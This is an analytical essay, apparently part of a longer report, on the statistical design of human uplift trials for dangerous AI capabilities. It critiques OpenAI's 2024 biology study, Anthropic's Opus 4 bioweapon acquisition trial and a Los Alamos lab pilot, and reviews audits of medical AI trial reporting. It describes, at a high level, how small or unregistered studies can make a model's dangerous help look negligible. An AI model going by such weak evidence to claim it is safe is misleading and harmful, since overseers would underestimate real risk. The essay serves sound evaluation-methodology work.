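Medical regulators mainly worry about approving a drug that does not work. They limit the chance of a false positive to 5% but tolerate a 10% or 20% chance of missing a real benefit, because the company bears most of that loss. A company that runs too small a trial will probably fail to win approval, so it has a reason to recruit enough people.

A developer testing its model for dangerous capabilities has the opposite incentive, because a small study is cheaper and more likely to find "no significant uplift". At 20% power, a study of a real effect will find no significant result four times out of five. Medicine has the same problem with side effects, because a company would prefer to find none.

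Suppose ten novices try a dangerous task with a chatbot's help and all ten fail. The true success rate could still be about 26%, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time (0.74<sup>10</sup>).

| People who tried, all without success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A 3% success rate sounds reassuring until one asks how many people might try.

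Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also recommend using lenient corrections for multiple tests and reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

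The recommendation of 95% power means little unless the developer also specifies the smallest effect that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a one-sided test with 95% power needs about 65 people per arm to detect a fivefold rise, but about 600 per arm to detect a doubling. A developer could meet the recommendation with the smaller trial and still have a good chance of missing a threefold rise.

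### Margins for a claim of safety

Medical researchers use non-inferiority and equivalence trials to show that a difference is small. In a non-inferiority trial, they test whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. An equivalence trial sets a margin in both directions. Both designs require evidence that the difference is within the margin, not just a failure to detect one, so a small, noisy trial doesn't support the claim by default.

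To test for equivalence, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out an effect above the upper margin, and the other checks whether they rule out an effect below the lower margin. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the margins. A claim that a model gives little dangerous help needs only the upper test.

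The 90% interval for the risk ratio in the Active Site trial has an upper limit of about 2.2. The trial therefore supports the claim that the models did not triple novices' success rate at the core tasks, but it does not rule out a doubling. The team had not registered a margin, so both conclusions were drawn after the fact.

A trial needs more people to rule out a smaller effect. If 6.6% of people succeed in both arms, a trial needs about 105 people per arm for a 90% chance of ruling out a rise of 10 percentage points, and about 420 per arm for a rise of 5 points.

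The margin depends on how much extra danger people will accept, so statistics cannot determine it. One starting point is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which linked a fivefold effect to a doubled likelihood of an outbreak. Anyone who finds that doubling unacceptable needs a margin below fivefold.

Contamination, noisy grading and bored participants all shrink the difference between arms, so they make non-inferiority easier to show. Medical statisticians therefore run two analyses in such trials, one by intention to treat and one of only the participants who followed the rules, and trust the result more if both agree.

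### OpenAI's 2024 biology study

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, January 2024) describes what was then, to OpenAI's knowledge, the largest study of AI's effect on people's access to biological threat information. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of the biologists and half of the students were randomly assigned to use GPT-4 along with the internet, and the rest used only the internet, which made four groups of 25. The biologists' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the standard version.

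Everyone attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 points for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the result was not conclusive.

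None of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two groups of people. If the correction covered all 50 combinations, the threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people per group, a true effect of 0.7 standard deviations would then have had less than a 25% chance of reaching significance, compared with nearly 80% without the correction. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant as a single test.

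The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized the correction described in that footnote. He argued that Bonferroni's method suits a researcher who tests many unrelated comparisons, but that this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. In his view, the correction had therefore hidden a result that readers should have seen as significant. He added that a study can't prove the absence of an effect, that 25 people per group were too few, and that the findings warranted a larger study with a single preregistered test.

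Marcus is right that the correction guarded against false positives, the less serious mistake here. OpenAI itself wrote that false negatives may be much worse in this kind of test, and that its sample could reveal only very large effects. But the report names no primary outcome among its five measures. Total accuracy may have been the natural choice, but registration exists to prevent researchers from choosing a primary outcome after seeing the results. If OpenAI had registered total accuracy as the primary outcome, the main test would have needed no correction.

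Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it, and Marcus described the experts with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed. The 95% interval around that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33, and the one-sided p-value is 0.17. This was also one of ten such comparisons, so the ratio may well be exaggerated.

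Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times if each result were an independent coin flip. The results were not independent, because the same people did all five tasks. If chance put a few stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised its scores on every task.

The press was reassured by the study, with reservations, and Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called it "good news, sort of". OpenAI's own position changed as its models improved. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that OpenAI later classified ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and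 run code, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI also said it would not wait for a biological threat event before deciding how many safeguards were enough, a policy that does not depend on a significant result from a human trial.

### Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial

Anthropic had even fewer participants when it tested Claude Opus 4, but it set thresholds for interpreting the result. In the trial, described in the model's system card, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

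| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. It concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the level that calls for stricter safeguards, and that Opus 4 was too close to that level to rule out that it had reached it.

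The two thresholds work much like margins, but Anthropic compared them with the ratios alone, not with an interval around each ratio. A control average of 22% instead of 25% would have raised Opus 4's ratio above 2.8. The system card's account of the trial does not define the "±" figures, and their meaning affects how much the trial can show. The ranges below are approximate 95% intervals for each possible meaning, assuming nine people per group.

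| Meaning of "±" | Ratio for Opus 4 | Ratio for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The interval for Opus 4 extends above 2.8 on every reading of the figures, so Anthropic was right not to rule out the risk. The trial supports the verdict on Sonnet 4 only if the figures are standard deviations. Anthropic had other evidence on Sonnet 4, including tests by outside experts, but it noted that the trial used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model. McCaslin and colleagues call trials like this one informative, but warn that their value may be limited if outsiders cannot scrutinize the methods.

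The upper threshold, a ratio of 5, was also flawed because no model could have reached it. The control average was 25%, so even perfect scores would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic listed an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. A model could have met it if the phrase meant a score of 80%, but not if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points.

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 standard before determining whether the model needed it. The company's policy required the higher standard for any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. Under such a rule, an inconclusive trial leads to more protection, whereas a developer that waits for statistical significance would add none.

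### The Los Alamos argument against significance testing

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, take a more radical view. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), they write that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies".

They reached this view after a pilot with ten laboratory employees who had never done hands-on biology. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Over three days, participants tried to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and make them produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, and those who failed could try again.

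On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had done so. Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin for only three of those four and two of those three. With groups of five, a one-sided test reaches the 5% level only if the groups differ by at least four successes, so the pilot could have detected only a very large effect.

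Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such tests are not useful because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use the AI and where they go wrong. They add that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

Observations from early runs support part of this argument. A version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. No statistical test is needed to show that this error happened, but a trial that recorded only success or failure would have missed it. The error suggests that instructions for operating equipment are one place where a safeguard could block misuse.

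Variation between people is a reason to use statistics. If five people with AI do better than five without it, close observation cannot show whether the AI helped or whether that group happened to include the more dexterous people. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with AI having improved people's skills, but the results are equally consistent with no improvement, as a confidence interval would have shown.

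AI developers sometimes need a yes-or-no answer. Anthropic had to choose a safety standard for Opus 4 seven months before the Los Alamos paper appeared, and other developers make similar choices with each major release. They can make these choices without significance tests, but they need some estimate of how large the effect might be.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest about 100 people in the AI group if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure. This size is meant to detect successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such case (0.99<sup>100</sup>). A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 299 people, and even then a single success would not prove that the person needed the AI. They accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal.

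### Getting more from the same participants

Researchers who can't afford hundreds of participants can use Bayesian pooling to combine results from several tasks, as Active Site did. This method moves each task's estimate towards the average. It moves uncertain estimates the most, which counteracts the exaggeration common in small studies.

Suppose AI raises success by an average of 4 percentage points across a set of tasks, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. One task shows a gain of 20 points with a standard error of 10. The weight on that task's own result is 5²/(5² + 10²), or 0.2, so the pooled estimate for that task is 4 + 0.2 × (20 − 4), or about 7 points.

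In the Active Site trial, pooling results across tasks changed the estimated ratio for the three core tasks from 0.79 to 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. On a logarithmic scale, that interval is about half as wide as the original one. Halving the width would normally take four times as many participants. Pooling narrows the interval by assuming that results on one task are informative about the others, and a critic who thinks cell culture has little in common with cloning can reasonably reject that assumption. Pooling could also hide a single task on which AI gives dangerous help.

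Bayesian results are easier to use in a decision because they assign probabilities to effects of different sizes. Hong and colleagues estimated a 77.8% probability that AI helped at all with the core tasks. If their estimate follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the probability that AI at least doubled success is about 7%. Policymakers can debate whether 7% is low enough, but a p-value of 0.759 gives them little to discuss.

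Graded outcomes give more information about each person than pass-or-fail results. If skill follows a bell curve and AI shifts it slightly, a pass mark that half of people reach keeps 64% of the information in the underlying scores. A pass mark that only 6% reach keeps about a quarter, so a trial that recorded only passes would need about four times as many people as one that used the scores. Active Site had registered an intermediate milestone for each task, and more people reached it with AI on every task except virus production. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest splitting a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, so that researchers can measure performance on the later steps among all participants.

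*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses graded scores on a larger scale. In this study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Blinded specialists rated each stage's accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated its probability of success. Uplift counted as "material" only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, but under this rule a small sample can still make a real effect look immaterial.

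The study also compared some people with themselves. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Such comparisons remove differences in ability between people, so they need fewer participants. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so any gain on the second day includes both the model's help and the benefit of extra time and a fresh look.

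Higher scores do not always mean more danger. In Anthropic's acquisition trial, the average score with Opus 4 was 63%, but every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. A graded scale works best alongside a count of plans that could succeed.

Pilot studies can show whether a task is too easy or too hard before the main trial. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person laboratory pilot from 2024 in which even those without Claude did surprisingly well on basic procedures. This left little room for AI to help, so Anthropic sensibly treated the lack of uplift as weak evidence either way. The Los Alamos task was also too easy to separate the groups well, while two of Active Site's core tasks were too hard.

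A pilot has to be fairly large to give a useful estimate of the success rate. Active Site planned for a rate of 18.8% and got 6.6%. If ten people try a task, the chance of exactly one success is 29% at the first rate and 36% at the second, so that result would barely distinguish between them. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots or longer trials. Researchers should also avoid taking the expected effect of AI from a pilot, because a promising pilot result is likely to be exaggerated. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would change a decision.

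Researchers can correct a bad guess partway through a trial if they enrol people in stages. They check the overall success rate without separating the arms, then recruit more people according to a rule in the registered plan. Active Site could not have done this easily because all its participants started together.

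## How often do these failures appear in the AI literature?

To find out how common failures such as underpowered trials and switched outcomes are, someone has to count them across many published studies. Medical researchers have done this for AI more thoroughly than anyone else, partly because they had a checklist to compare studies against. That checklist, CONSORT-AI, was published in 2020 and adds 14 items about the AI system to the 37 items of the general CONSORT standard.

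### Two reviews of medical AI trials

Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports on 73 trials. Nearly all the trials tested language models. Two reviewers independently judged whether each report covered each AI item. Only 23.0% of the reports gave full details of the model's version, and 33.8% fully described how people handled the AI's input and what expertise they needed.

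Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) reported a much more favourable result in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*. They reviewed 65 medical AI trials from the two years after the checklist came out, and the median trial met 90% of its items.

The 90% median is for scores across all 51 items, 37 of which are not specific to AI. A report that met all 37 general items but only nine of the 14 AI items would score 46 out of 51, or 90%. The median can also be high when many reports each miss a few items. Only two of Martindale's 65 trials met every item, and Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found that most of 41 trials did not fully follow reporting guidelines.

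But the general items explain little of the gap between the two reviews. On the AI items alone, the 2024 review's median was still 86%. Reports met an average of about 82% of those items in the 2024 review and about 49% in the 2026 review.

| What a report should state | Met in the 2024 review | Met in the 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 100% | 99% |
| Version of the AI | 20% | 23% |
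| Whether and how others can access the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |
| How the team found and analysed the AI's errors | 77% | 36% |
| How the AI's output affected decisions | 100% | 51% |
| How people handled the input, and the expertise they needed | 97% | 34% |
| How the team obtained and selected the input | 97% | 12% |
| How the team dealt with poor or missing input | 63% | 0% |

Stricter marking probably explains part of the difference. Ko and colleagues split each item into detailed questions (eight for the item on poor or missing input), and a report met the item only if it answered every question that applied. When they gave partial credit instead, the score for people's handling of the input rose from 34% to 69%, and the score for obtaining and selecting the input rose from 12% to 46%. Martindale and colleagues also counted an item as met when it did not apply to a trial, whereas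 Ko's team left such items out of the calculation.

The technology had also changed. About half of the earlier trials tested software for medical images or endoscopy, and only seven tested chatbots. A team can set a minimum resolution for an X-ray but not for a question that a patient types. Ko and colleagues marked a report down on input selection if participants could type whatever they liked, although they also argue that the checklist needs rewording for such systems. The 0% for poor or missing input therefore reflects a checklist item that doesn't suit chatbots, as well as careless reporting.

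The two reviews report nearly the same results for the AI's version and access to it. These figures are probably the most dependable in the table, because the two teams used different trials and different marking rules.

### Which AI did people use?

The 23% figure for model versions is easy to misread because the item covers more than the model's name. All but two of the 74 reports named the model family, such as GPT. To meet the item in full, a report had to give the exact version, say whether it changed during the trial, and say whether earlier studies had used the same one. A report that gave only the exact version got partial credit.

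Still, a model family's name is not enough to identify a treatment. Ko and colleagues point out that "GPT-4" has referred to several models that perform differently. Only 27% of the reports included the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything), and the checklist has no item for it.

The checklist also omits temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which GPT-4o diagnosed four emergency cases 250 times at each of several temperatures. Accuracy fell from 100% at the lowest setting to 89.4% at the highest, and the average number of different diagnoses rose from 4.5 to about 26. Two trials that correctly report the model version could still have tested noticeably different treatments if their temperatures differed.

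Reports were also much less informative about lay users than about professionals. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions and what users needed to know to interpret it. Only six of the 38 reports on tools for laypeople did so. This gap matters for human uplift studies because their participants are often novices. If a report doesn't say how much training they had, readers can't tell whether a small effect came from a weak model or from participants who didn't know how to use it.

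Nine of the reports said they had followed CONSORT-AI. They met 64% of the AI items, compared with 47% for the rest. The checklist may have helped, but careful teams are also more likely to use one. The nine reports were no more likely than the rest to state which version of the AI was used.

### Design, analysis and sample size

A trial can be run well or badly regardless of how completely it is reported, so reviewers rate its risk of bias separately. They ask whether features such as a predictable assignment list, heavy dropout or unblinded grading could have distorted the result.

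| Review | Trials | Low risk | Some concerns | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in healthcare | 54 | 30% | 48% | 22% |
| Tools that predict patients' risks | 65 | 26% | 38% | 35% |

The first row comes from *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* and the second from *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*. A smaller review, *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, covers eight trials. Five had at least one outcome at high risk of bias, mainly because of selective reporting or how researchers measured outcomes. The other three raised some concerns on every outcome.

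A rating of "some concerns" is often unavoidable in an AI trial. In the healthcare review, the most common reason was that participants could see whether they had the AI and might have behaved differently as a result. High-risk ratings usually came from poor allocation concealment, high dropout, self-reported outcomes with no objective check, or a lack of registration. These ratings are more worrying because their causes are easier to prevent.

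These ratings do not show that AI trials are worse than other trials. The review of prediction tools also included tools based on traditional statistics. Of the trials of those tools, 43% had a high risk of bias, compared with 18% of the trials of deep learning tools, which are AI tools that use many-layered neural networks. The difference between types of tool could easily be due to chance (p = 0.395).

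In the same review, 60% of trials did not use or mention intention-to-treat analysis, and about 30% did not estimate the sample size they needed. The 60% figure probably overstates the problem, because it would include trials that analyzed everyone in their assigned arm but didn't use the term.

Many of the trials that Martindale and colleagues reviewed also described blinding and assignment poorly. Eighteen of the 65 gave no details of blinding, 24 were unblinded, 21 blinded one group and two were double-blind. Only 51% said who drew up the assignment list, who enrolled participants and who assigned them. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a recruiter could have seen the next assignment.

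Nobody has yet counted how often chatbot trials use a weak comparison. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* is the plan for a review that would do so. It gives the example of a trial that compares an engaging chatbot with minimal educational material, where patients may improve because they enjoyed the attention, regardless of the quality of the chatbot's advice.

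Sample sizes are easier to compare. The median trial had 186 participants in the 2024 review and 100 in the 2026 one, close to the median of 110 among the human uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues covered. A trial that splits 100 people equally between two arms has 80% power to detect an effect of 0.56 standard deviations, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. On a pass-or-fail task, that is roughly equivalent to the success rate rising from 50% to 76%. A quarter of the trials in the 2026 review had 50 participants or fewer. With 50, the smallest effect a trial can detect with the same power is about 0.8 standard deviations.

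A small sample can be adequate if the expected effect is large or if each person works both with and without the AI (a crossover design). Only seven of Ko's 74 reports used a crossover design. Many of the others could have missed a moderate effect, and the significant effects they found are probably overestimates on average.

### How many AI trials are registered?

Estimates of registration rates vary widely, mostly because researchers use different denominators. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles*, found that only 6.6% of 28,248 publications on AI in clinical settings gave a registration number. But that total came from a broad search of titles, and many such papers report no trial. For example, a team that tests a model on old X-rays has no participants to enrol and would not normally register.

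HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes a study of 1,357 AI devices authorized in the United States. Of these, 2.5% had a link to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. The figure does not show what share of trials go unregistered, because the study started from devices rather than trials.

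*Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots*, a review of chatbots that assess the risks of surgery, provides a closer comparison. Of the ten studies it checked, one had registered before enrolling patients, another registered 15 months after enrolment began, and the other eight had no accessible registration record. Some of these were not trials either, and ten studies are too few for a reliable percentage.

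*Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies* reports that 53% of 130 recent randomized trials were registered prospectively. These were trials in general, so failure to register in advance is not unique to AI research. No comparable figure exists for trials in which people use AI.

A figure for how often these failures appear would be hard to produce, because registry entries often don't make clear what people did with the AI. In *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials*, Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) retrieved 5,828 records from ClinicalTrials.gov using AI-related search terms. They ran all of them through OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which classified 958 as not using AI.

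Human reviewers then classified a random sample of 100 records. They agreed with the model that about 85 involved AI, but in 23 they disagreed with it about whether people interacted with the AI. Some of these disagreements may have been the model's mistakes, but the reviewers were also sometimes unsure, and most of the disputed cases concerned whether a health professional had interacted with the AI or had merely been present. Auditors cannot count the trials that tested AI's effect on people if the registry doesn't show whether people used it.

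### Comparing registries with articles

He and colleagues also come closest to measuring outcome switching in medical AI. They identified 3,710 registered AI studies, of which 1,106 were complete. Teams had posted results on a registry for 101 studies and published articles on 380. Only 26 studies had both, which gave 28 pairs of registry results and articles to compare.

| What differed between registry and article | Pairs, out of 28 |
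|---|---|
| Number of primary outcomes | 6 (21%) |
| Description of the primary outcome | 4 (14%) |
| Number of secondary outcomes | 19 (68%) |
| Number of adverse events | 16 (57%) |

Of the six pairs with a different number of primary outcomes, the article gave more than the registry in four and fewer in two. The difference was most lopsided for adverse events, where 15 of the 16 articles that disagreed with the registry reported fewer. Journals' length limits could explain some omissions, but someone who read only the article would still think the AI had caused less trouble than it did.

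The 21% does not show that these trials did better than medical trials in general, for which Jones and colleagues found a median of 31%. First, with only 28 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 41%. Second, He and colleagues compared articles with the results posted on the registry, not with the plan each team registered at the start. A team that switched its primary outcome and reported the new one in both places would have shown no discrepancy.

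The 26 studies are also unusual, because few teams publish their results twice. He et al. suspect that other trials were registered late, since 181 articles appeared within a year of the trial's start. But a team running a chatbot trial that lasts an afternoon could easily register it, recruit participants and publish within a year. To find out which trials were registered late, an auditor would have to compare each trial's registration date with the date its first participant enrolled.

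### Human-computer interaction

Many studies of how people work with AI come from human-computer interaction, a branch of computer science that tests tools and interfaces on people. In *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues audited random samples of papers from CHI, the field's leading conference, with 118 from 2017 and 127 from 2022.

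*Embracing Transparency* (Chakravorti, Gautam and Rajtmajer, 2024) cites several of that audit's results. In 2022, 7% of papers shared raw data and 17% shared processed data. The share that published their interview questions rose from 2% in 2017 to 25% in 2022. Only 57% followed good practice on consent forms, and fewer justified their sample size.

A team that interviewed hospital patients may have good reason not to publish the transcripts, so we shouldn't expect every study to share its data. But privacy doesn't prevent a team from explaining its sample size. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether the team chose 24 people because the study needed that many or stopped at 24 because the result had become significant.

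Researchers in neighbouring fields also rarely share their data. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) examined 296 papers on how children respond to robots. It found that 83% gave no access to their data and 8% gave full access. Although studies of children raise privacy concerns, the reviewers classed only four papers as unable to share data for that reason.

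Preregistration was rare in human-computer interaction when *Apéritif* (2022) examined it, and the existing plans varied widely in detail and in how well they matched the published papers. Chakravorti and colleagues found similarly little experience with preregistration when they interviewed 18 early-career researchers in the United States in 2024. Only two had ever preregistered a study, and four had not heard of the practice. Seven of the 18 did purely qualitative work, such as interviews, where preregistration is less common, but even among the 11 who also used quantitative methods, only two had preregistered.

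The interviewees mentioned a lack of training, time and clear rewards, and several thought a push from the major conferences would change habits. Journals had done little to encourage openness either. Ballou, Warriar and Deterding (2021), in *Are You Open?*, scored the field's journals on how well their rules supported transparency, using a 29-point scale. The most common score was 0, the average was 2.5 and the highest was 15.

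Some of this research does not suit a fixed plan. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, consider preregistration valuable for controlled experiments but doubt its use in design projects, where the aim changes as the work proceeds. A rate calculated across all papers therefore exaggerates how often researchers neglect preregistration. Safety claims need the rate among experiments that compare people with and without an AI system, which none of these audits gives.

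### An experienced reader's testimony

Collins (2025) is harsher in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*. He has written about the subject for nearly a decade and has read hundreds of experimental papers, most recently to find ways to improve financial decisions with AI. He reports that almost no studies are preregistered, samples are too small, and researchers leave themselves many ways to analyse the same data. He estimates that fewer than 10% of the papers have their data in an open repository.

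Collins also asked many authors for data and materials. About 20%, mostly economists and business researchers, replied within a day and sent them. Most of the others never answered, and he singles out computer scientists for not replying.

This is Collins's personal account, and he does not present it as a survey. He doesn't list the papers or explain how he chose and scored them, so nobody can repeat the count. Someone looking for practical ideas will also read different papers from someone who picks them at random. Authors may ignore a stranger's short email for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

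But his estimate of data sharing agrees with the audits, which found rates of 7% to 17% at CHI and 8% in child-robot research. He also sees no trend in the right direction, which is harder to accept given the rise in published interview questions at CHI. He could still be right about experiments, because interview questions are used in a different kind of study.

Collins doubts that the field will have a public replication crisis like psychology's. Many experiments use an AI model or interface that the team built for the purpose, and few outsiders will pay to rebuild it. He expects practitioners to discard bad ideas when they fail in use. That may work for an interface meant to improve loan decisions, because a company can measure the decisions. It works much less well for a claim that a model gives novices little help with weapons, since the first practical test could be an attack. Collins's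 other advice suits such claims better. He recommends changing your mind only slightly after one striking result and waiting for independent teams to repeat it with a registered plan.

### Mistakes in the audits

Auditors make some of the same choices they criticize. Martindale and colleagues looked at a sample of trials, saw that abstracts often failed to specify the type of AI model, and decided not to enforce that part of the item. The score for the item was 89%. Although they disclosed the decision and sensibly explained that a short description in an abstract tells readers little, they relaxed a standard after seeing how many trials would fail it.

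Ko and colleagues registered their review and then changed the eligibility rules and the search strategy. They list the changes and acknowledge that these determined which trials were in the sample.

The date of registration also matters for audits. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe the abilities of AI models, states that it registered its hypotheses and coding rules before the preprint went online. This alone does not show that the plan came before the data, since a team could collect the data, write the plan and then post the paper.

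Human raters make mistakes too. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* had chatbots score AI trials against CONSORT-AI and compared the results with earlier human ratings. Where the scores conflicted, the researchers rechecked the text of 41 trials and found that some of the mistakes were the human raters'.

An automated audit can easily check simple facts, but it misses deeper problems. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) used a program called statcheck, which recalculates p-values from the other numbers in a paper. Statcheck correctly flagged reporting errors and raised no false alarms. But conference reviewers found major errors that it could not detect, where the statistical analysis did not suit the experiment's design.

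### The trials behind safety claims

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI safety studies switch their primary outcomes. The medical audits cover tools for patients and doctors, and the audits of human-computer interaction mix experiments with many other kinds of work. The evidence on safety trials consists of individual cases. Four studies from earlier sections show how much the documentation varies.

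| Trial | Sample | Registration | Analysis plan | Assessment | Primary outcome compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, laboratory biology | 153 | Before the first participant | Registered before unblinding | Blinded, mostly by instrument | Same outcome, with one success threshold lowered and disclosed |
| Recchia and colleagues, oversight of AI answers | 192 and 106 | Yes, for both experiments | Part of the registered plans | Against known correct answers | Registered comparison kept, with changes disclosed |
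| OpenAI, biological threat information | 100 | None cited | None cited | Blinded graders | No primary outcome named |
| Anthropic, acquiring a biological weapon | 8 to 10 per group | None cited | Thresholds for the result, but no public plan | Outside consultancy | No public plan to compare |

The last column includes only changes that the teams disclosed. The table also cannot show that registered safety trials are honest and unregistered ones are not. Teams that register and list their own deviations are probably the least likely to hide a change, but they also give critics the most to find. OpenAI and Anthropic gave critics no planned outcome to compare with the published result, so the lack of a recorded change does not show that they made none.

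The current literature is also too small for an audit to settle the question. Nine of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues covered were public. Even if all nine were registered and an auditor found no switching, the true rate could still be as high as 28%, close to the median in medicine. An auditor would need about 80 registered trials to estimate a rate of around 30% to within 10 percentage points.

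A larger audit would still cover only published studies. A developer with an unwelcome result can leave the whole trial unpublished instead of switching the primary outcome, and comparing papers with their plans would not reveal that.

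## Where do clinical rules fit AI studies badly, and what has been proposed?

Medicine's rules developed around treatments that stay the same for years, made by companies that need a regulator's permission to sell them. Neither condition holds for AI, but most of the difficulties that AI researchers report are familiar. Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems their interviewees described into nine groups and judged how far each one comes from the nature of language models. They rated only one as native to language models, which is that the treatment can change silently in the middle of a study. Four others, including contamination and the choice of control condition, have precedents, but the usual remedies work less well. They consider the usual remedies largely adequate for the last four, which are unrealistic tasks, unrepresentative participants, secrecy and results that date quickly.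 Though familiar, all four are serious objections to resting a safety claim on a trial.

### Results about last year's model

Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week Active Site trial, according to Luca Righetti's essay for METR. Many trials take much longer. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) examined 741 AI projects in the main registry for economics trials and found an average planned length of 11.3 months, long enough for more than three generations of models. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so a long trial cannot inform the release decision.

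This objection is weaker when a trial finds a danger. If novices do much better with an older model, a more capable successor will probably help them at least as much, so the developer can still act on the result. A reassuring result goes out of date sooner, because the next model may lack the weakness that held people back.

Results from the control arm also stay useful longer than results from the AI arm. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how well novices could do without AI. Righetti points out that a later finding of, say, a 15-point gain will now be easier to interpret. A later trial would still need its own control arm, because people's skills and ordinary software keep changing.

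Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about every six months, alongside the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. The trials would show how well benchmark scores predict what people can do, and developers would rely on the benchmarks between trials. If policymakers needed constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as models appeared. Righetti accepts this plan only where a developer can reverse a release, because a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

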